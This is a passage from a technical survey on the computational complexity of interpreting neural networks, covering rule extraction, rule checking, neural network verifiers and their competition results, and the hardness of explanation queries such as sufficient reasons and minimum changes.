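Finding the single conjunction that agrees with the network on the most inputs is also hard if the conjunction may be long. The earlier network for a formula F shows why, provided the candidates include a rule that never fires, such as "x1 and not x1". If F is unsatisfiable, the network always outputs 0, so this rule agrees with it perfectly and any rule that sometimes fires makes mistakes. If F has a satisfying assignment, the conjunction that lists all n feature values of that assignment agrees with the network on one more input than the rule that never fires. The best conjunction can therefore fire if and only if F is satisfiable. We could tell whether F is satisfiable by finding the best conjunction and checking it for a contradiction, which is easy.

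Even computing a rule's exact fidelity is hard. The fidelity of a rule that never fires is the share of inputs on which the network outputs 0, so computing it amounts to counting satisfying assignments, which is #P-hard.

Short rules are much easier to find if an approximate answer is acceptable. With thirty features, there are 34,281 conjunctions of at most three conditions. We can run the network on random inputs and record how often each conjunction agrees with it. By a standard bound on sampling error, about 79,000 inputs are enough to estimate every agreement rate to within one percentage point, with 99% confidence. The conjunction with the highest estimated rate then has a true rate at most two percentage points below that of the best conjunction. The number of conjunctions grows roughly as n^k for n features and up to k conditions, so this method is practical only for small k.

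A rule can also have high fidelity but reveal little about the network. If a network outputs 1 on only a thousandth of its inputs, a rule that always outputs 0 has a fidelity of 99.9%, but it leaves out what a person would want to know, which is when the network outputs 1.

### The best single rule for data

Most published work on the best single rule starts from a list of labelled examples rather than a network. If some conjunction fits all the examples, an easy way to find one is to start with the conjunction of every feature and every negated feature, then delete each condition that some example labelled 1 fails to meet. The remaining conditions hold on every example labelled 1. They also exclude every example labelled 0, because they include all the conditions of any conjunction that fits the data.

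This method fails when even the best conjunction makes a few mistakes, because a single wrong label can delete a condition that belongs in the rule. The main theorem of *Robust Trainability of Single Neurons* (Höffgen, Simon and Van Horn, 1994) is that finding a perceptron whose number of mistakes is within any constant factor of the minimum is NP-hard. The paper proves the same result for conjunctions.

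The proof translates the hitting set problem, which is the problem of finding the smallest group of elements that includes at least one from each set in a collection. A simplified version of the translation is enough for conjunctions. If the sets are {1,2}, {2,3} and {3,4}, we make one example labelled 1 for each element, with only that element's feature on (1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001). We also make one example labelled 0 for each set, with the features of its elements on (1100, 0110 and 0011).

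Elements 2 and 3 hit all three sets. The corresponding rule, "not x2 and not x3", gets 0100 and 0010 wrong and the other five examples right. Any r elements that hit every set give a conjunction with r mistakes, and any conjunction with r mistakes can be turned back into at most r elements that hit every set. No rule can make fewer than two mistakes here, because {1,2} and {3,4} share no element, so hitting both takes two. Höffgen and colleagues repeat the features in several groups, which makes the translation work for perceptrons too. The size of the smallest hitting set is NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor, so the minimum number of mistakes is too.

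For learning algorithms, which draw their examples at random, the theorem depends on the slightly different assumption that RP differs from NP. RP is the class of problems that a fast randomised method can solve with a limited chance of missing a "yes". Höffgen and colleagues also proved stronger negative results for perceptrons whose weights are all 0 or 1. Such a perceptron is an M-of-N rule whose conditions contain no NOT, so this richer form of rule doesn't avoid the problem.

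Even if it is hard to find a rule that makes close to the fewest possible mistakes, it may still be possible to find one that is accurate enough. If the best rule is wrong on one example in a million, a rule that is wrong on one in a hundred makes ten thousand times as many mistakes, but it might be good enough. For conjunctions, researchers ruled out this possibility in stages. Early theorems showed only that it is NP-hard to find a conjunction that always gets at least 767/770 (about 99.6%) as many examples right as the best one, and a later theorem lowered the figure to 58/59.

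*Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) proves that even when some conjunction is right on 99% of the examples, it is NP-hard to find one that is right on 51%. The same holds if 99% is replaced by any percentage below 100 and 51% by any percentage above 50. The result can't be extended to 50%, because either "always 1" or "always 0" is right on at least half of the examples. The theorem also covers methods that may return any perceptron instead of a conjunction. It therefore applies to decision lists, which are chains of "if …, else if …" rules, because a perceptron can compute any such chain.

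The proof constructs examples labelled 1 and 0 whose features have nearly the same statistics. If a perceptron spreads its weight over many features, its weighted sum has almost the same distribution for both labels, so its accuracy is little better than chance. A perceptron that does better must rely on a few heavily weighted features, and Feldman and colleagues show how to use those features to find an approximate solution to a constraint problem already known to be NP-hard.

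The difficulty depends on the source of the mistakes. Feldman and colleagues note that conjunctions and perceptrons remain efficiently learnable when each label has the same independent chance of being flipped, but their theorem concerns mistakes that may follow any pattern. A network departs from a simple rule on the same inputs every time, so the guarantees for random noise don't carry over to rule extraction. The best method they cite for matching the accuracy of the best conjunction without those guarantees takes about 2^√n steps, ignoring smaller factors in the exponent. It outputs a weighted vote of parity functions, which few people would accept as a readable rule.

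These theorems about data also apply to networks, but only when the inputs come from a fixed list. For any list of examples in which no input has both labels, we can build a network that outputs the right label for every listed input. It has one hidden unit for each example labelled 1, and that unit is on only for that example's input. No input in the hitting set construction has both labels, so it is also NP-hard to find a conjunction whose number of disagreements with a given network on a given list of inputs is within a constant factor of the minimum. Access to the weights doesn't help, because they contain no information beyond what is in the list.

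This argument applies when we measure fidelity on a list of inputs, such as a set of test examples. It fails if we measure fidelity over all 2^n inputs, because the memorising network outputs 0 on almost all of them. A rule that always outputs 0 then matches the network almost perfectly, however badly it does on the list.

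## How hard is it to check whether a rule holds?

Wurm proved that checking whether a rule holds for every input to a ReLU network is coNP-complete for propositional, oblique, M-of-N and monotonicity rules. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can check these rules in polynomial time on every network, even when the rule is short.

One hardness proof is enough for propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules, because a propositional rule is an oblique rule whose inequalities each involve a single variable, and an oblique rule is an M-of-N rule with only one condition on its list. Wurm turns a monotonicity rule into an oblique one by placing two copies of the network side by side, giving input x to the first and input y to the second. "If no feature is lower in y than in x, then N(y) is at least N(x)" is then an oblique rule about the combined network.

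### Building a formula out of ReLU units

The hardness proof translates a formula into a network, as the earlier proof for threshold units did. But the inputs are now real numbers, so the network also has to handle an input like 0.6, which is neither true nor false. Wurm's basic component is a function that clips a number to the range from 0 to 1:

f(z) = max(0, max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1)).

This is 0 when z is negative, z when z is between 0 and 1, and 1 when z is larger. For each variable xi, the network computes one value for xi and one for NOT xi:

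f(2·xi − 1) and f(1 − 2·xi).

These values are 1 and 0 if xi is 1, 0 and 1 if xi is 0, and both 0 if xi is 1/2. They are never both positive. For each clause, the network adds the values of the clause's three literals (variables or negated variables) and caps the sum at 1. The output unit adds the clause values, subtracts one less than the number of clauses, and outputs 0 if the result is negative. The output is therefore 1 when every clause has the value 1, and less than 1 otherwise.

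The rule to check is "if every input is between 0 and 1, then the output is less than 1". For the formula (x1 OR x2 OR NOT x3) AND (NOT x1 OR x2 OR x3), three inputs give these results:

| Input | First clause | Second clause | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | f(1 + 1 + 1) = 1 | f(0 + 1 + 0) = 1 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | f(1 + 0 + 1) = 1 | f(0 + 0 + 0) = 0 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| (0.6, 0.9, 0.6) | f(0.2 + 0.8 + 0) = 1 | f(0 + 0.8 + 0.2) = 1 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 |

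The input (1, 1, 0) makes the formula true and breaks the rule. The input (1, 0, 0) makes the second clause false and does not break the rule.

The third input breaks the rule although none of its values is 0 or 1. Rounding it to (1, 1, 1) gives an assignment that makes the formula true, and rounding works the same way for any input with a positive output. No clause value exceeds 1, so the output can be positive only if every clause value is positive. A clause with a positive value has a literal with a positive value, and rounding makes that literal true. So if the formula has no satisfying assignment, the network outputs 0 on every input and the rule holds. If the formula has one, that assignment breaks the rule.

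We can use the same network to show that monotonicity is hard to check, with a shortcut that Wurm uses for networks with yes/no inputs. We first run the network with every feature set to 1. If the output is 1, the formula is satisfiable and we can stop. If the output is 0, the network is monotone exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, because raising the remaining features of a satisfying assignment to 1 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

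### Certifying a counterexample

With yes/no features, an input that breaks a rule is a short disproof, so rule checking is in coNP. With real-valued features, nothing obvious limits how many digits such an input needs. Sälzer and Lange point out in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) that an NP method can guess real numbers only if their written length is bounded.

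Wurm's certificate avoids this difficulty by listing which ReLU units are active and which of the rule's inequalities hold, instead of giving the input itself. For an M-of-N rule, it also lists which of the N conditions hold, so the checker can count them. Once we know which units are active, the network is a linear function of its input and all the remaining requirements are linear inequalities. Linear programming can then decide in polynomial time whether some input satisfies them all.

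The network for the two-clause formula has 25 ReLU units, with three for each of its eight clipped values and one for the output. In one pattern of active units, x1, x2 and NOT x3 have positive values, the first clause's sum is above 1, and the second clause's sum is between 0 and 1. The first clause then has the value 1, and the second clause and the output both equal 2·x2 − 1. The output can reach 1 only if x2 = 1, and the other requirements then reduce to x1 ≥ 1/2 and x3 ≤ 1/2. The linear program therefore has solutions, such as (1, 1, 0), so this pattern is a valid certificate.

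Without a certificate, a checker may have to check up to 2^25 (about 34 million) patterns, although most of them can't occur. It can refute the rule by finding one pattern whose linear program has a solution, but it has to exclude every pattern to prove the rule.

### When the rules themselves are hard

Wurm also proves coNP-completeness for Boolean networks, which have yes/no inputs, threshold units, and weights and biases of −1, 0 or 1. The hardness proof for propositional rules uses any network and a rule whose "if" part is a formula F and whose "then" part is impossible. The rule holds exactly when F is never true.

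This argument does not depend on the network and would work even for one that always outputs 0. It shows only that a rule can contain a formula that is hard to analyse. The proof for M-of-N rules on Boolean networks has the same weakness, because it treats propositional rules as a special case. The ReLU proof does not have this weakness, because the formula is in the network and the rule consists of a range for each input and a limit on the output. The theorem for Boolean networks still holds for simple rules, since the threshold-unit translation works with the rule "the output is 0 for every input".

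If the "if" part of each rule is a single conjunction, the rules themselves no longer make checking hard, and they are easy to check on a perceptron. We set the features that the rule doesn't mention to their worst values and see whether the weighted sum stays on the right side of the threshold. We can use the same check to find out whether some of an input's feature values are a sufficient reason for its output, meaning that they force that output whatever the other features are.

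Two of Wurm's questions concern a set of rules without any network. The set is consistent if some network could obey all the rules, and exhaustive if the rules allow at most one output for each input. Neither property implies the other. The rule "if x ≤ 0, the output is 0" is consistent but not exhaustive, because both the function that is always 0 and max(0, x) obey it. Adding "if x ≥ −1, the output is 1" makes the set exhaustive but inconsistent, because the rules then require both 0 and 1 for every x from −1 to 0.

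Wurm proved that deciding either property is coNP-hard for propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules. The proof for consistency uses a set of rules based on a Boolean formula F. One rule requires the output to be 0 on every input, and the others require it to be 1 on every yes/no input that makes F true. These rules conflict exactly when F is satisfiable.

With yes/no features, a version of the exhaustiveness argument needs only short conjunctions. We turn each clause of F into a rule that sets the output to 0 when the clause is false. For example, (x1 OR x2 OR NOT x3) becomes "if not x1 and not x2 and x3, then the output is 0". These rules determine the output on every input exactly when every assignment makes some clause false, which means that F is unsatisfiable. Gaps in even such simple rule sets can therefore be hard to find. Contradictions are easy to find, because two conjunctions can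 both apply to some input unless one requires a feature that the other forbids. Checking every pair among a thousand rules takes at most 499,500 comparisons.

Some cases are easy for real-valued inputs as well. Every constant function obeys every monotonicity rule, so a set containing only monotonicity rules is always consistent and never exhaustive. Wurm also shows that propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules are consistent if there is a gap between the regions where they apply and each rule permits at least one output. For example, a network can obey "if x ≤ 0, the output is 0" and "if x ≥ 1, the output is 1" if its output rises gradually in between. If the second rule applied whenever x > 0, no ReLU network could obey both, because its output can't jump from 0 to 1.

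Most of the hardness results for consistency and exhaustiveness lack matching upper bounds. Wurm asks whether consistency of M-of-N rules is in Sigma-2-p. The answer may depend on the size of the smallest network that obeys a consistent set of rules.

### Earlier results under another name

Researchers who verify neural networks had already studied the search for an input that breaks a rule, often under the name of reachability, so Wurm's claim that nobody had tried to verify extracted rules before is too strong. In 2017, Katz and colleagues published the Reluplex algorithm and a proof that deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Deciding whether the rule holds is therefore coNP-complete, so much of Wurm's main theorem restates a known result. Wurm's treatment of M-of-N rules and results on consistency and exhaustiveness go further.

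Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one layer and simple conditions on the input and output, even with very few different weights and biases. A network's rules can therefore be hard to check even when the network is shallow. In an expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), they showed that the problem is in NP for every piecewise linear activation function and supplied a bound missing from an earlier proof.

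Thrun was already checking extracted rules in the 1990s with validity interval analysis, which gives each unit in the network an interval that its activation must lie in. To check "if the input is in this box, then the class is C", the analysis sets the input intervals to the box and the output interval to the range for the opposite class. It then tightens the intervals one layer of weights at a time. Going forward, it uses linear programming to find the lowest and highest value that each unit can take, given the intervals of its neighbours. Going backward, it finds which activations in the earlier layer are compatible with the intervals in the later one. If the intervals become contradictory, no input in the box can produce the opposite class, so the rule holds.

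The method is sound, meaning it never proves a false rule, because it removes only activations that can't occur. But it is incomplete, meaning it fails to prove some true rules. Thrun explained that the linear programs treat each layer separately, which leaves the intervals wider than necessary. Between layers, the method keeps only one interval per unit and discards information about which activations can occur together.

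A small ReLU network shows the problem. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, and three hidden units:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), h2 = max(0, x1 − x2), h3 = max(0, x2 − x1).

The output is h1 + h2 + h3. It never exceeds 1, so the rule "the output is less than 1.5" is true. But each hidden unit by itself can take any value from 0 to 1. If we assume that the output is at least 1.5, any two hidden units could add up to that much, whatever the value of the third. The analysis therefore can't narrow the interval of any hidden unit or input, and it stops without proving the rule.

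Thrun used the method to produce rules as well as to check them. The program started from a single input and enlarged the box around it in small steps as long as the analysis could prove the rule. In a test on a network that modelled a robot arm, the rules classified joint angles as safe or as driving the arm into the table. One rule with only two conditions covered 17.1% of all joint positions. But the first 100 rules covered 47.8% on average, and 10,000 rules covered only 84.4%, because the rules became increasingly specific near the boundary between safe and unsafe positions.

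### What current verifiers can settle

Most leading verifiers now combine such bounds with case splitting, a method called branch and bound. The three-unit example needs only one split, on whether h2 is active. If h2 is inactive, an output of at least 1.5 would require h1 and h3 to be at least 1/2 each. That is possible only at x1 = 1/2 and x2 = 1, where the output is 1. If h2 is active, h3 is 0 and the same argument applies with x1 and x2 exchanged. Checking two cases therefore proves the rule, although three units have eight on/off patterns. In the worst case, the number of cases still grows exponentially with the number of units.

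The annual competition VNN-COMP tests these programs on standard hardware. Each check consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 3,618 checks on 553 networks. The verifier α,β-CROWN took first place, as it had the year before. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, give its results for each group of checks, where "settled" means that it either proved the property or found a counterexample:

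| Task in 2025 | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per check | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image classification (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | at most 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| Image classification (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 175 of 200 |
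| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 129 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers (ViT) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 125 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to check. α,β-CROWN settled every check on VGG16 but only 62.5% of those on vision transformers with about 2,000 times fewer parameters. The percentages are not directly comparable, though, because the organisers of the transformer task had removed the checks that a simple method could prove.

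These successes also cover much less of the input space than an extracted rule usually would. Each transformer check concerns a single image and allows every pixel value to change by at most 1/255, and some of the VGG16 checks vary only one pixel. The tasks that come closest to covering a region as large as a rule's have smaller networks or fewer inputs. One, cersyve, checks safety properties over the whole range of possible states, on networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 of these checks, and NeuralSAT, which came second overall, settled 10. Another task includes explicit if-then rules about the remaining lifetime of aircraft components, on networks with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters. Six of the seven verifiers settled all 62 of its checks, which also included robustness and local monotonicity.

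Until 2026, the competition's standard format could not express properties that involve running the same network on two inputs, such as a general monotonicity rule. Ladner and colleagues report that the new format can, and the 2026 competition included 50 monotonicity checks for collision-avoidance networks.

To turn the hardness proof into a test, Edoardo Manino built 100 ReLU networks from random formulas with up to 100 variables, using a construction inspired by Katz and colleagues. Half of the formulas were satisfiable. In 2025, three verifiers settled all 100 checks, which is consistent with coNP-completeness because that is a worst-case result. Another verifier, PyRAT, found a counterexample for all 50 satisfiable formulas but proved the property for only 9 of the 50 unsatisfiable ones.

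Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to check. The tool ReluSplitter rewrites a network without changing its function, so that fewer of its units are always active or always inactive over the inputs in question. A verifier then has to split the problem into more cases. In 2025, the verifier α,β-CROWN settled 77.7% of the checks on a mixture of original and rewritten networks.

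Allowing more time does not always let a check finish. Ladner and colleagues describe 60,000 checks on image classifiers trained specifically to be provably robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per check, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 checks, or about 5%. For one network, it ran out of time on 14.33% of checks.

A verifier can also give a wrong answer. One task in the 2025 competition consisted of 50 false properties with well-hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample to every one, but NeuralSAT classified 12 of the properties as true, and a verifier called CORA classified 18 as true. Rounding also causes problems. Wurm's theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round, and Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another.

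## How hard is it to explain a single decision?

Someone who disputes one decision wants to know which features of their own case settled the output, or what they would have to change to get a different one. They don't need rules for the whole network. Barceló and colleagues turned such questions into computational problems to test the common belief that decision trees and linear models are easier to interpret than deep networks. For a given question, they count one kind of model as more interpretable than another if answering the question for the first kind is in a lower complexity class.

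They chose four questions, which they call explainability queries. The table gives the answers for the perceptron with weights 5, 3, 2 and 1 and threshold 6, on the input 1110, for which the output is 1.

| Query | Question | Answer for 1110 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Can changing at most k features change the output? | Yes for k = 1, since 0110 gives 0 |
| Minimum sufficient reason | Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | Yes for k = 2, no for k = 1 |
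| Check sufficient reason | Are the values of these particular features a sufficient reason? | Yes for x1 and x2, no for x2 and x3 |
| Count completions | If we fix some features, how many ways of filling in the rest give output 1? | 7 of 8 if we fix only x1 = 1 |

### Explaining a perceptron's output

The weighted sum on 1110 is 5 + 3 + 2 = 10, which is 4 more than the threshold. This slack lets us free some features, which means no longer fixing their values. A freed feature might take the value that lowers the sum most. Feature x4 is already 0, so freeing it cannot lower the sum. Freeing x3 can lower the sum by 2, freeing x2 by 3 and freeing x1 by 5.

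If we start with the features that use the least slack, we can free x4 and x3. That leaves a slack of 2, which is too little to free x2. The values of x1 and x2 are therefore a sufficient reason for the output. No single feature is enough, because freeing even the three features that use the least slack would use 5. The values of x1 and x3 are another sufficient reason of the same size, because freeing x4 and x2 uses only 3.

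We find the minimum change by flipping the features that lower the sum most. Flipping x1 takes the sum from 10 to 5, so one change is enough. Both methods only need to sort the features and add up weights, so they are fast for any perceptron.

The order in which we free features matters. On the input 1111 the slack is 5, and if we start with the features that use the least slack, we are left with x1 and x2 again. If we free x1 first, it uses all the slack and leaves x2, x3 and x4. This set is called subset-minimal because we can't drop any of its features, but it is not a smallest sufficient reason, since x1 and x2 are enough.

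### What hidden layers change

Barceló and colleagues answered all four queries for three kinds of model. Their decision diagrams are "free", meaning no path tests the same feature twice, and include decision trees as a special case. Their multilayer networks have ReLU hidden units and a yes/no output.

| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
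| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Sigma-2-p-complete |
| Check sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For multilayer networks, the minimum change query is in NP because a proposed change can be checked by running the network on the changed input. The hardness proof translates the vertex cover problem: given points and edges that each join two points, find the smallest set of points that touches every edge. The network has one feature per point and needs only one hidden unit per edge. For an edge between points 1 and 2, that unit computes max(0, 1 − x1 − x2), which is 1 if both features are off and 0 otherwise. The network outputs 1 when every hidden unit outputs 0.

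The network outputs 0 when all features are off, and the smallest change that makes it output 1 is to switch on the features for the vertices in a smallest vertex cover. If the edges are {1,2}, {2,3} and {3,4}, that takes two changes, such as switching on x2 and x3. Switching a feature on never changes this network's output from 1 to 0, so the query is hard even for monotone networks.

Checking a sufficient reason means checking a rule whose "if" part is a single conjunction, so it is coNP-complete by the same argument as rule checking in general.

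Finding a smallest sufficient reason is hard because there are exponentially many sets of features to consider, and checking just one of them is already coNP-complete. Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem is Sigma-2-p-complete by a translation from another problem in Umans's work on DNFs: shortening a given rule by deleting conditions.

A fast verifier would remove only one of these difficulties. With it, we could free the features one at a time, keeping each one free if the output still can't change. This always finds a subset-minimal sufficient reason with one check per feature, but the input 1111 shows that the result may be larger than necessary. There may also be too many sufficient reasons to compare. For majority on 21 features, with every feature on, any 11 features form a smallest sufficient reason, so there are 352,716 smallest ones.

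Counting completions is #P-complete for multilayer networks because, if a network computes a formula and we fix no features, the count is the number of assignments that make the formula true.

### Where the simpler models are hard

A decision tree seems to explain itself, since each input follows one path and the tests on that path are a sufficient reason for the output. But the path can be longer than necessary. Consider a tree that tests x4, x3, x2 and x1 in that order for as long as each is 1, and outputs 1 if all four are. If it finds a 0, it does the following:

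- at x4, it outputs the value of x3;
- at x3 or x2, it outputs the value of x1;
- at x1, it outputs 0.

On the input 1111, the path has four conditions, but "x1 and x3" is already a sufficient reason. If x4 is off, the tree tests x3, which is on. If x4 is on and x2 is off, it tests x1, which is on.

Barceló and colleagues build a tree like this from any directed graph without cycles. When the tree finds that a point's feature is off, it checks whether any point with an arrow to that point is on. The sufficient reasons for the all-ones input are then the graph's dominating sets, which are sets of points that together have an arrow to every point outside the set. In the example, the arrows run from 1 to 2, 1 to 3 and 3 to 4, so {1, 3} is a smallest dominating set. Finding a smallest dominating set is NP-complete, so finding a smallest sufficient reason is too, even for trees.

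This query is easy for perceptrons, but counting the inputs that give a particular output is hard. A perceptron with positive weights outputs 0 on exactly the sets of features whose total weight is below the threshold. Counting these sets is the same problem as counting the sets of items that fit in a knapsack with a weight limit, which is #P-complete. The difficulty depends on weights with many digits, since counting is easy when the weights are small integers.

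Barceló and colleagues also show that a fast method can approximate the count for perceptrons to within any chosen percentage. No such method exists for multilayer networks under standard assumptions. One reason is that if the true count is zero, an estimate within 50% of it must also be zero, so even a rough approximation would be enough to determine whether a formula has a satisfying assignment.

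Neither of the simpler models is therefore more interpretable than the other on all four queries. Minimum sufficient reasons are easier to compute for perceptrons than for decision diagrams, but counting is harder. Every query is at least as easy for both models as for multilayer networks, although counting is equally hard for perceptrons and multilayer networks.

### Does depth matter?

All the hardness results for multilayer networks hold even for a small, fixed number of layers, so the standard complexity classes don't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues therefore used parameterised complexity, which treats one part of the problem as a small number k, here the number of features we may change. Trying every set of at most three changes to an input with 1,000 features takes about 167 million runs of the network. For a fixed k, the number of runs grows roughly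 as the number of features raised to the power k. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some method solves it in a running time where k affects only a separate factor, not the exponent on the input size.

Vertex cover is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is k, the maximum number of vertices allowed in the cover. While an edge is uncovered, one of its two ends has to go into the set, so we try both. After k such choices we have explored at most 2^k possibilities, however large the graph is. The reduction from vertex cover therefore doesn't show that small changes are hard to find, and the depth result needed a different proof.

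That proof places the minimum change query in a hierarchy of classes, W(Maj)[1], W(Maj)[2] and so on, which correspond roughly to circuits with 1, 2 or more layers of majority gates. For networks with 3t + 3 layers, the query is hard for level t and belongs to level 3t + 7. The query therefore belongs to level 10 for 6-layer networks (t = 1) and is hard for level 11 for 36-layer networks (t = 11). If each level is strictly harder than the one before, as theorists assume, finding a minimum change is harder for 36-layer networks than for 6-layer ones.

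The theorem covers networks whose weights have few digits relative to the number of units. It cannot be used to compare networks of 6 and 12 layers, because the two bounds are too far apart. It also applies to only one of the four queries.

Barceló and colleagues define interpretability only in terms of worst-case running time, while most definitions refer to people's subjective understanding. They don't claim that theirs is the right account, and they point out that the ranking of models depends on the choice of queries.

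Another limitation is that the classes measure running time relative to the size of the model. Queries that take polynomial time in the size of a tree may still be impractical if the tree is too large to build, as a tree that computes parity can be. The table compares a tree and a network of similar size, which may compute very different functions.

### Reasons that hold with high probability

A sufficient reason has to hold however the other features are filled in. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021) argues that this is too strict for images. Changing a small patch of an image can often change its classification, so a sufficient reason has to cover a large part of the image, even if the object is small.

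They relax the definition by choosing a probability δ. A set S of features is δ-relevant for the input x if

Prob(N(y) = N(x), given that y agrees with x on S) ≥ δ,

where y is a random input. For the running perceptron on 1110, x1 alone is 7/8-relevant, while a strict sufficient reason needs two features.

The relaxed problem is probably harder than the one with δ = 1. When δ = 1, a single counterexample rules out a candidate set. With any smaller δ, we have to determine whether the share of inputs that keep the output is at least δ, which is a counting problem. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems that an NP algorithm could solve if it were given immediate answers to questions about whether most inputs have a given property. This class includes all of Sigma-2-p.

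Some of this difficulty comes from borderline cases. If δ is 0.9, we might accept any set that reaches 0.9, reject any set at or below 0.85, and allow either answer in between. Random sampling can then check a candidate set, but finding a small one is still hard. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, for d features and any α between 0 and 1, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a set within a factor d^(1−α) of the smallest size unless P = NP. Returning all d features is useless as an explanation but always within a factor of d, so the theorem leaves little room for a better guarantee.

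Anchors, a practical explanation method from 2018, looks for conditions on an input that keep the output the same with high probability under random changes. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that their hardness results extend to it.

### Reasons restricted to realistic inputs

We could also ignore inputs that would never occur, instead of allowing exceptions at random. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, give the example of a decision tree that classifies images as "0" or "1". A set of pixels might guarantee the answer "0" for every image of a digit, yet not be a sufficient reason, because the tree answers "1" for some picture of a cat that contains the same pixels.

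To exclude unrealistic inputs, researchers often train a second model, a detector, that recognises realistic ones. A sufficient reason then has to hold only for inputs the detector accepts. Every ordinary sufficient reason still qualifies, and smaller ones may too. But finding an explanation also requires reasoning about the detector, and Amir and colleagues show that, for a wide range of queries, this is at least as hard as explaining the detector itself.

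The proof uses classifiers that single out one input x, for example by outputting 1 on x and 0 on every other input. Any change to x then alters the output, so a small realistic change that alters it exists exactly when the detector accepts another input close to x. All the difficulty therefore comes from the detector.

If the detector is a multilayer network, explaining a decision tree or a perceptron becomes as hard as explaining a multilayer network. The minimum change query becomes NP-complete and the minimum sufficient reason query becomes Sigma-2-p-complete, although both are easy for a perceptron without the detector.

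Explaining a perceptron's decision becomes hard even when the detector is also a perceptron. Suppose the classifier outputs 1 if the total weight of the features that are on is at least T, and the detector accepts an input as realistic if the same total is at most T. If all features are off at first, a realistic change that turns the output on must bring the total to exactly T. Finding such a change to at most k features means choosing at most k weights that add up to T, which is an NP-complete problem. Adding a detector does not make the problem harder in this way for decision diagrams and multilayer networks, because we can combine a classifier and a detector of the same kind into one model of that kind.

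A good detector may not be available. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that detecting unrealistic inputs is itself hard, and that a practical detector only approximates the intended range of inputs. An explanation then holds for whatever inputs the detector accepts.

### "Even if" explanations

Explanations can also describe how much could change without affecting the outcome. *Even-if Explanations* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that rejects job applicants only if they want part-time work and a monthly salary of at least $5,000. The model accepts an applicant who wants full-time work on site for less than that, and would have accepted them even if they had asked for remote work and a higher salary.

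Alfano and colleagues define the best such explanation, called a semifactual, as the input that differs from the original in as many features as possible but has the same output. For the running perceptron on 1110, flipping x4 raises the slack from 4 to 5. Flipping x3 and x2 then uses up all 5. The result, 1001, differs from the original in three features and still has output 1. Flipping x1 as well would give 0001, which has output 0.

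Finding the largest change to an input that keeps the output the same has the same complexity as finding the smallest change that alters it. Both problems take polynomial time for perceptrons and decision diagrams and are NP-complete for multilayer networks. The hardness proof starts from the problem of finding the largest set of points in a graph with no edge between any two of them. It uses a network that has one input for each point and outputs 1 as long as no edge has both ends switched on. If every input starts off, the largest number we can switch on without changing the output is the size of the largest such set.

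Several semifactuals can be equally far from the original. The applicant above could instead have asked for remote, part-time work at the lower salary. Alfano and colleagues therefore let users state which features they would rather change. For multilayer networks, adding these preferences makes the problems they study coNP-complete instead of NP-complete. For the simpler models, they found polynomial-time methods for a restricted class of preferences.

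### From one input to the whole model

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, found that questions about a whole model are harder than questions about one input for some models but not for others. They define a global sufficient reason as a set of features that is a sufficient reason for every input. Two inputs that agree on these features always have the same output, so the remaining features never affect the output.

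The smallest global sufficient reason consists of exactly those features that can affect the output on some input. There is therefore only one, and no search through combinations is necessary. In each cell of this table, the first entry is for a single input and the second is for the whole model:

| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check sufficient reason | P / P | P / coNP-complete | coNP-complete / coNP-complete |
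| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete / P | P / coNP-complete | Sigma-2-p-complete / coNP-complete |
| Is this feature necessary? | P / P | P / P | P / coNP-complete |
| Count completions | P / P | #P-complete / #P-complete | #P-complete / #P-complete |

For multilayer networks, Bassan and colleagues note that a verifier can find the smallest global sufficient reason by checking, for each feature, whether changing that feature can ever change the output. The number of calls to the verifier is therefore proportional to the number of features.

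For perceptrons, by contrast, questions about a single input are easier than questions about the whole model. On a single input we know how much each feature adds to the sum, but a question about the whole model involves every possible sum. Suppose a perceptron has three features with weights 9, 7 and 4, a fourth with weight 1, and a threshold of 11. The fourth feature matters only if some of the other weights add up to exactly 10. None do, so the first three features are a global sufficient reason. For long lists of large whole-number weights, nobody knows a fast way to check whether some of them add up to a given number.

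A feature is necessary for an input if every sufficient reason for that input includes it. This is easy to check for a single input, because it holds exactly when flipping that feature alone changes the output. A feature must pass this test on every input to be necessary for the whole model, as each feature does in the parity function.

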